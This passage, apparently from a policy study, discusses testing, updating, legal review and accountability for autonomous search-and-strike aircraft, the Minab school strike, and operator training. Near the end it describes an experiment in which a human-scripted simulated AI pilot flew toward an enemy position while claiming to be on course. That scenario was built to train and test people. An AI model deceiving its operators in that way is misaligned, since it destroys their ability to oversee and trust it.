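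Releasing the update to two aircraft first gives some further protection, but a week of flying yields only 14 sorties, which is enough to catch obvious faults but probably not a modest rise in the failure rate. A fault that appears in one sortie in ten has a 77 per cent chance of showing up in that time, while a fault that appears in one in a hundred has only a 13 per cent chance.

The manual calls on testers to support ways of returning a fielded system to an earlier version or a safer mode. Crews should keep the old version aboard, because the link may be jammed when they need it. If the old version can't handle the decoy that prompted the update, the safer mode is better. In that mode, the armed aircraft would keep searching with its weapons locked.

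### When units run different versions

Staged updates and jamming both leave a force with a mixture of software versions. The Navy wants language models to run aboard warships and with Marine units even when those ships and units lose communications, according to The Decoder's *The Pentagon's new AI playbook treats slow adoption as a bigger risk*. A ship that has been out of contact for a month may therefore use an older model than its headquarters.

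Staff may misread disagreements between systems running different software versions. Suppose two aircraft photograph the same truck, and only one reports it as military. An officer who thinks they run the same software may attribute the difference to the camera angle, when an update caused it. An update can also change how often the system is right at a given confidence score. At 90 per cent confidence, the old version might be right nine times out of ten and the new version only seven times out of ten. If both must consult an operator when their confidence is below 90 per cent, the new version will make more mistakes without asking.

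Every report should carry a software version number, and the order should state which versions may take part. If aircraft coordinate directly with one another, testers also need to try combinations of versions. Four versions make six pairs of different versions, so a force that updates weekly should retire old ones promptly.

Some variety in software versions is useful, though. A commander might leave five aircraft on the previous version for a while, as a reserve in case a fault affects every aircraft on the new one. This works best if both versions have passed their tests and the staff know which version each aircraft runs.

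### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The DoD directive on autonomous weapons requires a new senior review of an approved weapon if its algorithms, missions, operating environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures "substantially differ" from those of the approved version, putting it outside what officials approved. Because countermeasures are on the list, even a small software change might require a review if it is meant to defeat an entirely new kind of decoy.

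The testing rule, in Section 3, is broader. It covers any change to an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon after initial operational testing. Testers must check that the change has not degraded critical safety features, using automated tools where feasible. The section does not mention learning, but its phrase "any further changes" is broad enough to include it, and the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) interprets the directive as requiring new tests when machine learning changes a system's operating state.

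An operating state describes the system's status, such as searching, tracking or returning to base. Each new or revised state needs its own tests. A change to the rules for moving between states may require new operational tests of the whole weapon. Testers could see from those rules whether an update let an armed aircraft go from tracking to attacking without waiting for approval.

A retrained classifier is harder to fit into this scheme. The aircraft may search, track and attack under the same rules as before but start tracking ambulances because the classifier now labels them as launchers. Testers who looked only for new states would miss this change, so they also have to compare how the old and new versions classify vehicles.

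### What "substantially" means for a weekly update

The directive doesn't give a number for "substantially". If every weekly update counted as substantial and needed both senior reviews, officials would have to conduct 104 reviews a year for a single weapon. If none counted, the weapon in service might have little in common with the approved one after a year.

Small changes can also add up. Suppose the approved classifier wrongly flags 1 per cent of civilian vehicles, and each weekly update adds a tenth of a percentage point. Each update looks minor compared with the one before it, but after 20 weeks the rate has tripled. The directive's wording helps because it makes the weapon that officials approved the point of comparison for a modified one. Testers should likewise compare each update with the approved version, and keep that version as a permanent baseline.

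The officials could also define the permitted range of changes when they approve the weapon. For the armed search aircraft, they might allow an update if the new software keeps the same target classes and operating areas, flags no more than 1 per cent of civilian vehicles in the secret test set, and performs no worse than the approved version on ambulances and buses. Such an update could go ahead once the independent testers and the responsible official had signed for it, and any other would go back to the senior officials. The directive does not set out such a scheme, but its reference to the scope of the earlier approval seems to allow one. A service that is unsure whether a new review is necessary can ask the department's working group on autonomous weapons.

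Weekly updates would still leave too little time to test each version fully in flight. The fleet flies only 140 sorties a week, and it would need 300 successful sorties in a row to support a failure rate limit of 1 per cent, so most of the evidence for each version would have to come from recorded images and simulation. The secret test set also becomes less reliable with repeated use. If developers learn every week which version scored best on it, they will gradually tune the model to it, even if they never see its images. Testers can slow this by reporting few details and regularly adding new cases.

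Outside oversight is much slower. Congress requires an annual report on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons through 2029. A weapon updated weekly would change about 50 times between reports.

### The case for faster updates

Delay also carries risks. If a new decoy fools all 20 aircraft, a force that needs six months to respond may have to do without them for most of a campaign. Responding in six days would limit the loss to less than a week. Ryan quotes Robert Brovdi, commander of Ukraine's drone forces, as saying that new technology sometimes surpasses a drone before the force has finished buying it. He was describing procurement and gave no interval for software updates, but his remark suggests how quickly a tested system can become outdated in a war.

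The AI strategy that the US Navy published in July 2026 centres on speed. Its main measure is "Mean Time to Effect", the average time between capturing new data and producing a result on the battlefield. The process is to collect and move the data, classify it for security, analyse it, test and use the result, and apply the lessons in the next round. GovCIO Media & Research's *Navy CTO* quotes the strategy's prediction that in a long war "the force that learns and adapts faster will dominate its enemy".

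The strategy also adopts the department's January judgment that moving too slowly is riskier than imperfect alignment (AI behaviour that does not fully match what people intend). DefenseScoop's *SECNAV Hung Cao unveils plan for Navy* (2026) reports that an AI War Council, due by the end of December, is to "pre-authorize wartime modifications" to the rules for deploying AI. The U.S. Navy's *Acting Secretary of the Navy Signs Strategy to Weaponize Data* (2026) adds that decisions about risk should move to the lowest level. A ship's captain knows best how delaying an update would affect the ship, but may not know that the same update failed on another ship the day before.

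Mean Time to Effect could reward skipping tests, since dropping three days of testing from a six-day cycle halves it. The Navy could discourage this by counting an update only after it has passed its tests, and by publishing the share of updates that crews later roll back. The department's January strategy adds to the pressure by listing testing among the possible "blockers" and creating a monthly board that can waive requirements not set by law. Directive 3000.09 is policy rather than law, and the strategy does not expressly exempt it from these waivers.

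Whether a force should field an update without testing it depends partly on what the force can do while it waits for the results. Suppose a decoy causes 20 false reports a day, so a three-day test of the fix allows 60 more. Suppose also that one untested update in ten has a fault that causes 20 false reports a day and takes ten days to find. Skipping the test then leads to 20 false reports on average instead of 60, so it is the better choice for the unarmed aircraft. For the armed version, the commander can lock the weapons for three days and wait for the results. A force that stops testing also loses a good way to learn how many of its updates are faulty.

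A base under drone attack has no such safe pause, so the case for speed is much stronger there. Hegseth's September memo on defences against drones bars the services from repeating a safety review for the same system and use "unless a material change creates new risk", as ExecutiveGov puts it. Approvers must also use existing test results from other parts of the government to speed up their decisions. Hegseth issued a corrected version on November 5, with changes that mostly concerned which lawyers handle the reviews. That version tells officials to record delays and denials as a "risk of inaction", as Vincent (2026) reports in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*.

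Avoiding duplicate reviews makes sense if the second base gets the same jammer with the same software. But if the Army reviewed version 3 and the Navy receives version 5, someone has to run at least a quick regression test to find out whether the changes create new risk. The memo would work best if every safety review named the software version it covered and came with test cases the next user could run overnight.

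### When a better model makes a worse team

An update can also make the AI more accurate but make the human and AI together less accurate. Suppose the old classifier gets 10 out of 100 vehicles wrong, and eight of those are under trees. The supervisor has learned this, checks every report of a vehicle under trees, and catches all eight errors, leaving two. The new classifier gets six out of 100 wrong, but five of those are in the open. If the supervisor still checks only the vehicles under trees, five errors get through instead of two.

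Gagan Bansal and colleagues showed in *Updates in Human-AI Teams* (2019) that an update that improves an AI's performance can hurt the team's, because the AI no longer behaves as its users have learned to expect. They proposed penalising new errors during retraining, which keeps the AI's behaviour more familiar but can reduce its accuracy. The study is several years old and did not involve military crews, so it is better evidence that the effect exists than of how large it would be in a squadron.

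Testers can look for the problem by counting the cases that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong. In the example, if the old classifier was right about all five vehicles in the open, there are five such cases, which testers would miss if they looked only at the rise in accuracy. Testers should also have some crews work with the new version before release, because counting errors does not show which ones crews will catch.

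The notice to crews should then describe how the change affects their work, for example that the new version makes fewer mistakes under trees but more in the open, and that they should check its reports in both settings. Some changes will also require new training. If there is no time for training, the commander can keep the old version for crews who know it well, or have a second person check reports until the supervisors have learned where the new version fails.

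## Legal limits and accountability for harm

Knowing which software version an aircraft is running and how often it errs does not by itself make using it lawful. The law of armed conflict, or international humanitarian law, limits what commanders may attack and how, whatever weapon they choose. Most of the rules below come from the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. The United States has not ratified this treaty but accepts many of the same rules as customary law, which binds states without a treaty. The rules apply to states and people, not machines, so if an aircraft attacks a tractor, somebody who sent it may have broken the law.

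### What the law requires before an attack

Four duties apply to the armed version of the 20 search aircraft:

- Distinction: commanders may direct attacks only at fighters and military objectives, and may not use a weapon whose effects they cannot limit as the law requires.
- Proportionality: they may not attack if they expect civilian harm that would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage.
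- Precautions: they must do everything feasible to verify that a target is military, and must call off an attack if it becomes clear that the target is not.
- Weapons review: a state that develops or buys a new weapon must determine whether the law would forbid its use in some or all circumstances.

A pilot can apply the first three while looking at the target. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) points out that the person who activates an autonomous weapon may not know which target it will strike, or when and where. A commander therefore has to apply most of the law before take-off, to every attack the aircraft might make that afternoon.

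Good test scores are only part of what determines whether a system can be used lawfully. Wood notes that a system could reliably find and hit enemy vehicles without ever taking nearby civilians into account. If an aircraft correctly identifies a launcher beside a crowded clinic, attacking the launcher may still be disproportionate. A system that scores worse because it often holds its fire near civilians may be the more lawful choice.

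Article 36 of the protocol creates a duty to review weapons, but lawyers review a particular version. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, November 2026), a proposal for legal controls on AI agents, argues that an update, retraining or learning in the field should trigger the duty again, because the force is no longer using the system that the lawyers reviewed. Lawyers, like the officials who approve a weapon, could state in advance which changes their opinion covers.

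### How much unpredictability a commander may accept

The law requires commanders to estimate and limit the harm their attacks may cause, but it does not prohibit aircraft that choose unpredictable routes. No treaty sets a permitted error rate, and how much error commanders can accept depends heavily on where they use the weapon.

The classifier discussed earlier was wrong more often than right in the rear district, so attacking everything it flagged there would be hard to distinguish from attacking at random, and almost certainly unlawful. Near the front, where about one attack in 91 would hit civilians, using the same software might be lawful, provided that the commander could not feasibly do better.

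Whether an attack is lawful will often depend on whether checking the targets is feasible. Suppose an officer can check each target in one minute and catch 80 per cent of the errors. Checking the 455 vehicles that the classifier flags near the front would take about seven and a half hours and reduce the wrong attacks from five to one. That is feasible over farmland when no enemy is about to fire. A commander who skipped the check there would probably violate the duty to take precautions, even if five wrong attacks were not excessive. A captain facing a missile 80 seconds away has no time for such checks. The law therefore allows more error when waiting would be deadly and few civilians are nearby.

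A commander also needs some basis for estimating harm. The law does not require statistics, and commanders have always relied on experience. But experience with a neural network over bare fields is a poor guide to how it will perform over snow. A commander who has only ten trials in snow, all without a failure, and assumes that the failure rate is still below 1 per cent has not made a reasonable estimate.

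### Whether unpredictable weapons need their own prohibition

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which works to develop and promote the law of armed conflict, considers the existing rules insufficient. It wants a binding instrument that would prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people directly, and would restrict the rest, as Anews reports. Its 2021 position defines a weapon as unpredictable if its users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain its effects. In a working paper for the August talks in Geneva, the ICRC (2026) also proposed limiting the targets of autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as missile launchers. This would exclude a house that fighters are using.

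Whether such a ban would cover the armed search aircraft depends on what users have to predict. Nobody can predict which vehicle an aircraft will attack, but testers may be able to show that fewer than one sortie in 100 goes wrong over clear farmland. If a tested error rate is enough, the ban would cover weapons that nobody has tested properly or that commanders use outside the tested conditions, which would add little to a sound reading of existing law. If users must predict and explain every attack, the ban would cover nearly every weapon that picks its targets with a neural network, even if the weapon made fewer mistakes than soldiers do.

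The United States holds that existing law is enough to govern autonomous weapons. The Pentagon's *Law of War Manual* treats distinction and proportionality as duties of the people who use a weapon, and finds no general prohibition on autonomy. Russia made a similar case in September, according to a transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The Russian delegate saw no convincing reason for new restrictions, said autonomous weapons could reduce harm, and wanted each state to choose its own methods of human control.

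Supporters of this view can point out that the law already forbids the worst cases. An older chair's summary of the Geneva talks, described in Digital Watch's *Chair summary highlights GGE on LAWS' work*, listed as possible common ground that it is unlawful to use weapons whose effects cannot be limited as the law requires. Austria replies that, without shared rules, states will develop a "myriad of national approaches and interpretations". In Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), the organization, Amnesty International and the Stop Killer Robots coalition also warn of weaker accountability.

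The existing rule is sound, but Austria is right that it contains no test for compliance, so each government decides for itself, usually in secret, whether its own weapon complies. A treaty could help without banning much if it required every state to record a weapon's measured error rate, the conditions in which that rate holds and the date it expires.

### What the Geneva talks have produced

States discuss lethal autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with protocols on arms such as mines and blinding lasers. They decide by consensus, so a few governments can hold up an agreement. An expert group spent three years drafting elements of a possible instrument and adopted them on September 4, 2026. AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) puts the number of countries involved at 128. The UN's disarmament office, UNODA (2026),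 lists the final report as CCW/GGE.1/2026/3.

On predictability, the elements require that the use and anticipated effects of a weapon in different circumstances "can be understood", according to the summary that the group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, gave the following week. He had explained the wording on September 3, in a session recorded in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). Since actual understanding is hard to ensure, the draft required only that understanding be possible, which is a much weaker requirement. A commander who never opened the test report might not understand a weapon's effects even though they can be understood.

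The elements also require control and human judgment to ensure compliance with the law, and include measures on responsibility and accountability. The December 2025 draft, *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025*, called for operating these weapons under a responsible chain of command and control, with a human assessing the legal obligations. Armenia's delegate welcomed that the September 3 draft kept "a responsible human chain of command and control". The chair's summary of the adopted elements does not mention the chain of command separately, but states had already endorsed the idea in guiding principles in 2019.

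The group's description of an autonomous weapon depends on what the weapon can do, regardless of what its designers intended. Another United Nations transcript shows that, just before adoption, the chair put on record a distinction between a weapon limited to a particular formation chosen by people and one that picks its own targets within a class. The American directive draws the same distinction, and the armed search aircraft would fit both the group's description and the directive's. It seems that a drone that can choose its own targets would also fit both, even if its operators always approve each attack, because it has the capability.

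Governments already disagree about how much the elements bind them. Turkey joined the consensus on the understanding that the elements create no new obligations, set no new legal standard for human judgment, and do not require constant human control. Austria complained that a few delegations had forced fundamental changes at the last minute.

The review conference in November gave the expert group two more years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a binding treaty by the end of 2026, and 163 states had backed negotiations in a General Assembly committee the month before the conference. Yeni Safak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that the mandate uses "develop" because some delegations objected to "negotiate", and that the United States and Russia opposed a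 binding agreement. Commanders will probably have to work with existing law until at least late 2028.

### Who can be at fault

When an armed aircraft kills a civilian, investigators have to consider several people who made decisions at different times.

| Who | What they decide | What would usually put them at fault |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | When to start the aircraft and whether to stop an attack | Ignoring a clear warning, or failing to stop an attack when there was time |
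| Commander | Whether, where and under what rules to use the aircraft | Exceeding the approved limits, or leaving out a feasible check |
| Approving official | Which risks and conditions are acceptable | Approving the weapon despite known failures |
| Tester | What to measure and report | Concealing a failure, or certifying conditions that nobody tested |
| Developer | How the software works and changes | Hiding a known fault or an update |
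| State | All of the above, through its forces and officials | Its forces broke international law, even if no individual committed a crime |

Criminal liability also depends on a person's state of mind. People act with intent when they mean to attack civilians, or know that they will do so in the ordinary course of events. They act recklessly when they know of a serious risk and take it without justification. They are negligent when they miss a risk that a reasonable person in their position would have noticed. The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted recklessness as enough for the crime of attacking civilians, but the International Criminal Court generally requires intent and knowledge. National military law can extend to negligence. American law, for example, can punish a soldier for negligent dereliction of duty.

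If 1 per cent of sorties end in a wrong attack, the chance of at least one in a month of 600 sorties is 99.8 per cent. A commander who orders the month's flights is practically certain that a wrong attack will happen, but does not know where or when. That knowledge alone is a weak basis for a charge of intent, because the commander is still trying to hit only military vehicles. A government that builds a motorway also knows that people will die on it. The rules on proportionality and precautions are better suited to judging the commander's decision. In the rear district, however, more than half the attacks would hit civilians, and a commander could no longer credibly call the deaths accidental.

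### Why command responsibility fits machines awkwardly

Commanders can also be criminally responsible for crimes their subordinates commit. Under the statute of the International Criminal Court, this applies if a commander knew or should have known that forces under their effective command and control were committing or about to commit crimes, but did not take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent the crimes or have them investigated. Additional Protocol I is somewhat narrower, requiring that the commander at least had information pointing to the breach.

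An autonomous aircraft can't commit a crime because it has no intent or knowledge in the legal sense. If it kills a farmer, there may be no crime for which the commander could share the guilt. The duty to punish offenders also makes no sense for software, though grounding the fleet might prevent further harm. The "should have known" standard refers to crimes, whereas what a commander knows about an aircraft is usually its error rate.

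It is simpler to treat the aircraft as a weapon and the commander as the person who attacks with it. The commander then answers directly for choosing the weapon, the place and the safeguards. Command responsibility can still apply if a human subordinate misuses the aircraft, such as when an operator repeatedly sends the aircraft over a town against orders and the commander hears about it but does nothing.

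### The same death in three sets of circumstances

Suppose an armed aircraft labels a tractor as a missile launcher, attacks it and kills the farmer. Responsibility for the death differs across the cases below.

In one case, the aircraft was flying over clear farmland in daylight, with the approved software and a tested limit of fewer than one wrong attack in 100 sorties. The operator had no time to intervene. Nobody concealed anything, so the tester and the developer have a good defence. The main questions concern the official who accepted that rate and the commander who relied on it, since neither can claim that the error was a surprise. Blycha and colleagues point out that, in civil law, foreseeability concerns the kind of harm rather than the exact way it happens, so a machine's unpredictability is part of the foreseeable risk. Fault then depends on whether accepting the risk was reasonable.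 If ten minutes were available and an officer could have looked at the picture, the commander may be at fault even though the error rate was as promised. If no feasible check would have helped and the expected harm was not excessive, perhaps nobody broke the law.

In another case, snow covered the fields and the approval excluded use in snow. A commander who knew this and launched anyway took a risk that nobody had measured. That may be reckless unless the commander had a strong justification, such as a launcher about to fire on a town. But responsibility depends on who had the information. If a staff officer cut the line about snow to shorten the summary, much of the blame moves to that officer, although investigators would still ask why the commander had not considered the snow. If the order forbade flying and the operator launched regardless, the operator bears the most responsibility.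 The commander would also be implicated if the operator had done the same thing twice that week and the staff had reported it.

In the last case, the developer had sent out an update that tripled the error rate to 3 per cent, without telling the squadron or changing the version number. The commander followed every rule and is probably blameless for the farmer's death. Responsibility moves to the developer, and to any official who let updates reach the aircraft without a test. At this error rate, the earlier warning rule of three errors in a block of 50 sorties would be triggered in only about 19 per cent of blocks. An armed fleet therefore needs a stricter rule, such as locking the weapons after one wrong attack until the cause is found. Responsibility can quickly return to the commander, who will have a much weaker defence if the weapons stay active after the farmer's death and a second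 tractor is hit.

A developer at fault may never face a court. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the US Supreme Court shielded military suppliers from liability if they build to precise government specifications and warn the government of dangers that only they know about. A developer that hid an update from the government would not meet those conditions, but foreign victims of combat face other barriers. In 1992 a federal appeals court dismissed a suit against the US government and companies involved in building Aegis, brought by families of people who died on Iran Air Flight 655. So even when we can say who was responsible for a death, the victim's family sometimes cannot hold anyone to account.

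### The responsibility gap

Some philosophers doubt that anyone is responsible even in the moral sense. In *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias argued that it is fair to hold people responsible only for what they can foresee and control. The makers and operators of a machine that learns can't fully do either, so it can do things for which nobody is to blame.

Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). Programmers who disclosed that a weapon might attack the wrong targets have passed the risk to its users. Commanders accept some risk with any weapon, but the more a machine makes its own choices, the less fair it is to blame commanders for them. The machine can't be blamed either, because nobody can meaningfully punish it. Sparrow holds that a just war requires someone we can hold responsible for each death, and concludes that using such weapons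 would be unethical.

One reply is that a chain of human decisions always exists. Wood compares the people who use these systems to dog handlers, who remain responsible for an animal they cannot fully predict, and argues that this makes the lines of responsibility clear and traceable. Devitt accepts that people are not morally responsible for outcomes they could not have foreseen, but expects the planning that goes into an advance control directive to help them foresee more. Investigators could examine the directive after an incident, although Devitt acknowledges that it may not fully explain behaviour that nobody anticipated.

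Tracing a decision to a person does not show that the person did wrong. Six people may each have made a reasonable choice that contributed a little to the farmer's death. The measured bound narrows this gap in accountability considerably, because people tested and accepted the error rate. A gap remains when the harm falls within the accepted rate and everyone took reasonable care. The same can happen with human pilots, so it isn't a decisive objection to machines. But a pilot's mistake can at least be attributed to the pilot, and a force that buys thousands of aircraft with a known error rate is accepting many such deaths in advance.

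Another reply is to hold states liable for serious harm from autonomous weapons without proof that anyone acted wrongly, as the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof proposed in *War Torts* (2016). Existing law makes a state responsible for violations by its forces, but a reasonable mistake may not be a violation. Under this proposal, victims would not have to find out how the classifier worked, and governments would have a financial reason to reduce errors. At a failure rate of 1 per cent, the 20 aircraft would produce about six claims a month.

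States have sometimes paid in this way voluntarily. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of Iranians killed on Flight 655, without admitting liability. A legal duty to pay would be better for victims than a voluntary payment eight years after the deaths, but someone would have to enforce it against powerful states. Rich states might also come to treat the payments as a price for civilian deaths. Strict liability is therefore a good remedy for deaths that occur even when everyone has been careful, though it is a poor substitute for prosecution when someone was reckless.

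### Accountable officers and registers of delegation

Australia tries to prevent confusion by naming a responsible person in advance. The Australian Department of Defence's *Policy Settings for Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (2026) requires an identifiable Accountable Officer for the actions, outcomes and decisions of AI-enabled functions. The role passes to a new officer as the system moves, for example, from acquisition into service, and staff must document the handover. Before the handover, the outgoing officer must accept the system's risks, limits and controls in writing and explain them to the successor. Officers may delegate authority down the chain of command but remain accountable, and everyone else is accountable for their own contribution.

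For the armed search aircraft, this would mean that one named person had signed for the 1 per cent error rate, the exclusion of snow and the method of human control. That is better than six people each blaming another. But the policy's examples of Accountable Officers are capability managers, capability sponsors and design authorities, who may work far from the commander ordering the flights. The policy also sets no penalties. An Accountable Officer might have to explain an update that the developer hid, but that would not make the officer guilty of a crime.

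Blycha and colleagues would turn this paperwork into software. Under their proposal, Defence would register each AI system as a legal object tied to Defence as the responsible legal person. A signed digital document would name the Accountable Officer and the limits of the delegated authority, and each further delegation could only narrow those limits. Before the system acted, a separate mechanism would check the proposed action against the order and allow it, refuse it or refer it to a named officer. The mechanism would record each decision, even while the link was down. Their example is a fictional search-and-rescue aircraft that flies into the mountains with its limits stored on board and sends back its records when it reconnects.

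The register would be most useful against the hidden update, because regular checks would compare the software in use with the registered version. It could also enforce limits on area and time. It would not protect the farmer in the case where everything went as approved, because the mechanism would accept the classifier's wrong label and record the attack as properly authorised. The proposal also lacks field evidence, and Blycha and colleagues leave its use with lethal autonomous weapons to a later paper.

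Whatever the system, an inquiry into the farmer's death would need:

- the order in force, every change to it, and who made each change
- the software version, its test results and its approved conditions
- the name of the officer who accepted the error rate, and the information that officer had
- the images behind the attack, their age, and the label and confidence score the software produced
- what the operator saw, and how long the operator had to react
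- earlier errors and warnings, and what anyone did about them
- records of uneventful sorties, for calculating the error rate

An independent body should receive copies promptly, because the command that holds these records may be the one at fault.

### The strike on a school in Minab

On February 28, 2026, the first day of the American war with Iran, two Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, southern Iran. They killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). Iranian state media put the toll at 168 children and 14 adults. The United States has not publicly accepted responsibility, but officials involved in the Pentagon's unpublished inquiry anonymously told the newspaper that some personnel knew within hours that the strike was American.

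The school stood on land that had once belonged to a military compound, and American records still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility. Commercial satellite images show that walls and entrances separated it from the base by 2017. An intelligence analyst noticed changes as early as 2019 but logged them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database. Before the war, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had dismantled most of the Pentagon's units for reducing civilian harm, and Central Command's team had shrunk from ten people to one. Nobody from that team reviewed the site, though officials could not say whether a review would have caught the error.

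A UN fact-finding mission reported in September that the United States had not done everything feasible to verify the target, a failure that "went beyond negligence". It found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. The finding is not binding, and "reasonable grounds" is a lower standard than a criminal conviction requires.

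Whether anyone was reckless depends on who knew the information was old. The Daily Beast's *Pentagon Pete Goons’ Lethal Blunder Takes Another Dark Turn*, relaying CNN's reporting, says senior commanders bypassed database warnings about outdated intelligence on Iranian targets to move quickly. If the inquiry confirms this and shows that the warnings covered Minab, it will be much harder to call the strike an honest mistake.

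The inquiry's records have been hard to obtain even inside the government. *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (Cohen, 2026) reports that by early July nobody had ordered the detailed intelligence review that usually follows such a strike, and that Central Command had restricted the interviews to a few officers. A US official replied that the independent investigation was meant to replace that review. In October, *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* (The Straits Times) reported that Hegseth's advisers intended to withhold the findings until after the elections at the earliest. Both chambers' draft defence bills included language to compel the report's release.

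No published evidence shows that an AI system decided to attack the Minab school. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* (2026) makes the same point, and Central Command's chief has said that humans make the final decisions on targets. Anonymous officials said that staff entered the site into the Maven targeting platform with an outdated label, and that it appeared among the recommended targets for the first day. Maven helped cut work on target lists from hours to minutes. The officials said that some staff relied on it too much and expected it to flag old or inconsistent information. Palantir, which makes Maven, says that it is not responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault.

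On this account, the mistake in the record was human and predated the war, and the software may have worked as designed. AI could still have contributed if its speed, or misplaced confidence in it, led people to skip a check. To establish that, investigators would need to learn what Maven displayed about the age of the Minab information, who looked at it, and whether a slower review would have found the analyst's 2019 note.

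## How operators and commanders are trained

Some of the staff who prepared target lists for the Iran campaign reportedly expected the Maven platform to warn them about old information. They should have learned in training whether it would.

Soldiers learn to use most equipment by repeating an action that gives the same result each time, until they can do it without thinking. But the 20 search aircraft may fly 20 different routes on the same order, so memorising one route teaches a trainee very little. Supervisors need to know how widely the aircraft's normal behaviour varies and how to recognise abnormal behaviour. They also need to recognise when the tested bound no longer applies, and to avoid relying on the aircraft too much or too little.

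### Showing trainees the spread of behaviour

An instructor can run one simulated search many times, keeping the terrain, weather and vehicles the same, and have trainees plot every route on a single map. The map soon shows which ground the aircraft cover in every run and which detours they take only in some runs.

Seeing the whole range takes more runs than most people would guess. Suppose trainees record the length of the longest detour in each run. After n runs, the next result is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all n + 1, so the chance that it is a new longest or a new shortest is:

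2 ÷ (n + 1)

Someone who has watched nine runs and treats anything new as a fault will raise a false alarm on about 20 per cent of normal runs. After 39 runs, that falls to about 5 per cent.

Even 39 runs will probably miss a behaviour that occurs once in 100. The instructor can run the simulator 1,000 times overnight and pick out the rare cases, but trainees who see ten of them in an hour may decide that the aircraft are erratic. Showing a random sample first helps, followed by the rare cases labelled with how often each occurred. Devitt similarly suggests simulating swarms at high speed against many risks and using the varied results to help people develop guidance.

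Trainees can use a paper exercise to practise recognising when a bound has lapsed. The instructor hands out the aircraft's written bound and a dozen mission briefs, and asks which missions the bound covers. One brief might mention snow along the northern edge, and another might list a software version slightly newer than the tested one.

Laboratory work suggests that repeated experience brings people's trust in a system closer to how well it performs. In *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021), 75 people completed 40 trials with an automated aid, and those with a more reliable aid ended up trusting it more. But participants' general readiness to trust machines also affected how much they trusted the aid, so instructors can't assume that 40 runs will bring everyone to the same level of trust.

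Operators' trust can depend on a system's consistency as well as its reliability. The research survey *I can assure you [...] that it's going to be all right* (2017) describes experiments in which operators learned to trust a poor system as long as it behaved consistently. An aircraft that varies its routes can still fail consistently in certain places, such as under trees. Trainees should spend more time learning where it fails than learning its routes.

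### Predicting the next action

The instructor can also pause the simulation and ask what an aircraft will do next. Since nobody can know, the trainee should answer with a probability. Weather forecasters grade such answers with the Brier score:

score = (p − x)²

Here p is the probability the trainee gave, and x is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and the score penalises false certainty about a system that varies. If the aircraft turns towards a barn in 60 per cent of runs, a trainee who always says 60 per cent will average 0.24. One who always says 100 per cent will average 0.40, even though turning towards the barn is the most common action.

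Predicting errors is more useful than predicting turns. A trainee might estimate how many of the next 20 reports from under trees will be wrong, and then check them. The evidence for this exercise is indirect and comes from civilians. In *Meaningful Communication but not Superficial Anthropomorphism Facilitates Human-Automation Trust Calibration*, Carter, Loft and Visser (2023) had 98 undergraduates identify ships through a simulated periscope, with help from software that was right only half the time. Giving the software a human-looking face did little to calibrate their trust, but informative changes in its voice helped. That fits the idea that people rely on a machine more sensibly when they can anticipate its failures.

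### Planting faults

Instructors can use planted faults to train supervisors as well as to test them. Scoring has to count needless interventions as well as missed faults, because a trainee who stops every aircraft will catch everything. Suppose 10 of 40 runs contain a fault:

| | Faults stopped | Normal runs stopped | In 1,000 real sorties with 10 faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trainee A | 9 of 10 | 12 of 30 | Stops 9 faults and 396 normal sorties |
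| Trainee B | 8 of 10 | 1 of 30 | Stops 8 faults and 33 normal sorties |

Trainee B is a much better supervisor for an unarmed search. A commander might prefer Trainee A for an aircraft about to fire over farmland, where a needless stop causes a delay of a few minutes. Both figures also assume that trainees stay as alert in service as they were in a short exercise full of faults. Some sessions should therefore last a whole shift and contain at most one fault.

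*The Impact of Training on Human–Autonomy Team Communications and Trust Calibration* (Johnson, Demir and colleagues, 2021) compared ways of preparing people for planted faults. Sixty civilians worked in 30 pairs, each with a navigator and a photographer, to fly a simulated drone with what they believed was an AI pilot. The pilot was really a person in another room following a script. After 70 minutes of training, each pair flew five 40-minute missions, with two faults in every mission except the first. Some faults were equipment failures. In others, the pilot misunderstood messages or, in a simulated hijacking, flew towards an enemy position while claiming to be on course.

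Ten pairs received only basic training. Ten received "calibration" training, in which the researchers told them that the pilot was still in development and prone to mistakes, and had them work through a malfunction. For the other ten, the pilot in the practice mission asked for and passed on information after 20 seconds instead of 60, to get the humans into the same habit.

The pairs given this last kind of training, "coordination" training, overcame more of the pilot's failures than those with basic training, and photographed targets faster. Pairs with calibration training performed no better than those with basic training. They trusted the pilot more at the end, but on only one of two questionnaires, and higher trust after a string of failures is not obviously better calibrated. Neither kind of training made a measurable difference in handling equipment failures, though the researchers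 had expected coordination training to help. The experiment had only ten pairs in each group, so it needs to be repeated before a force bases a course on it. Still, it suggests that practising how to respond to a machine's faults helps more than being warned about them.

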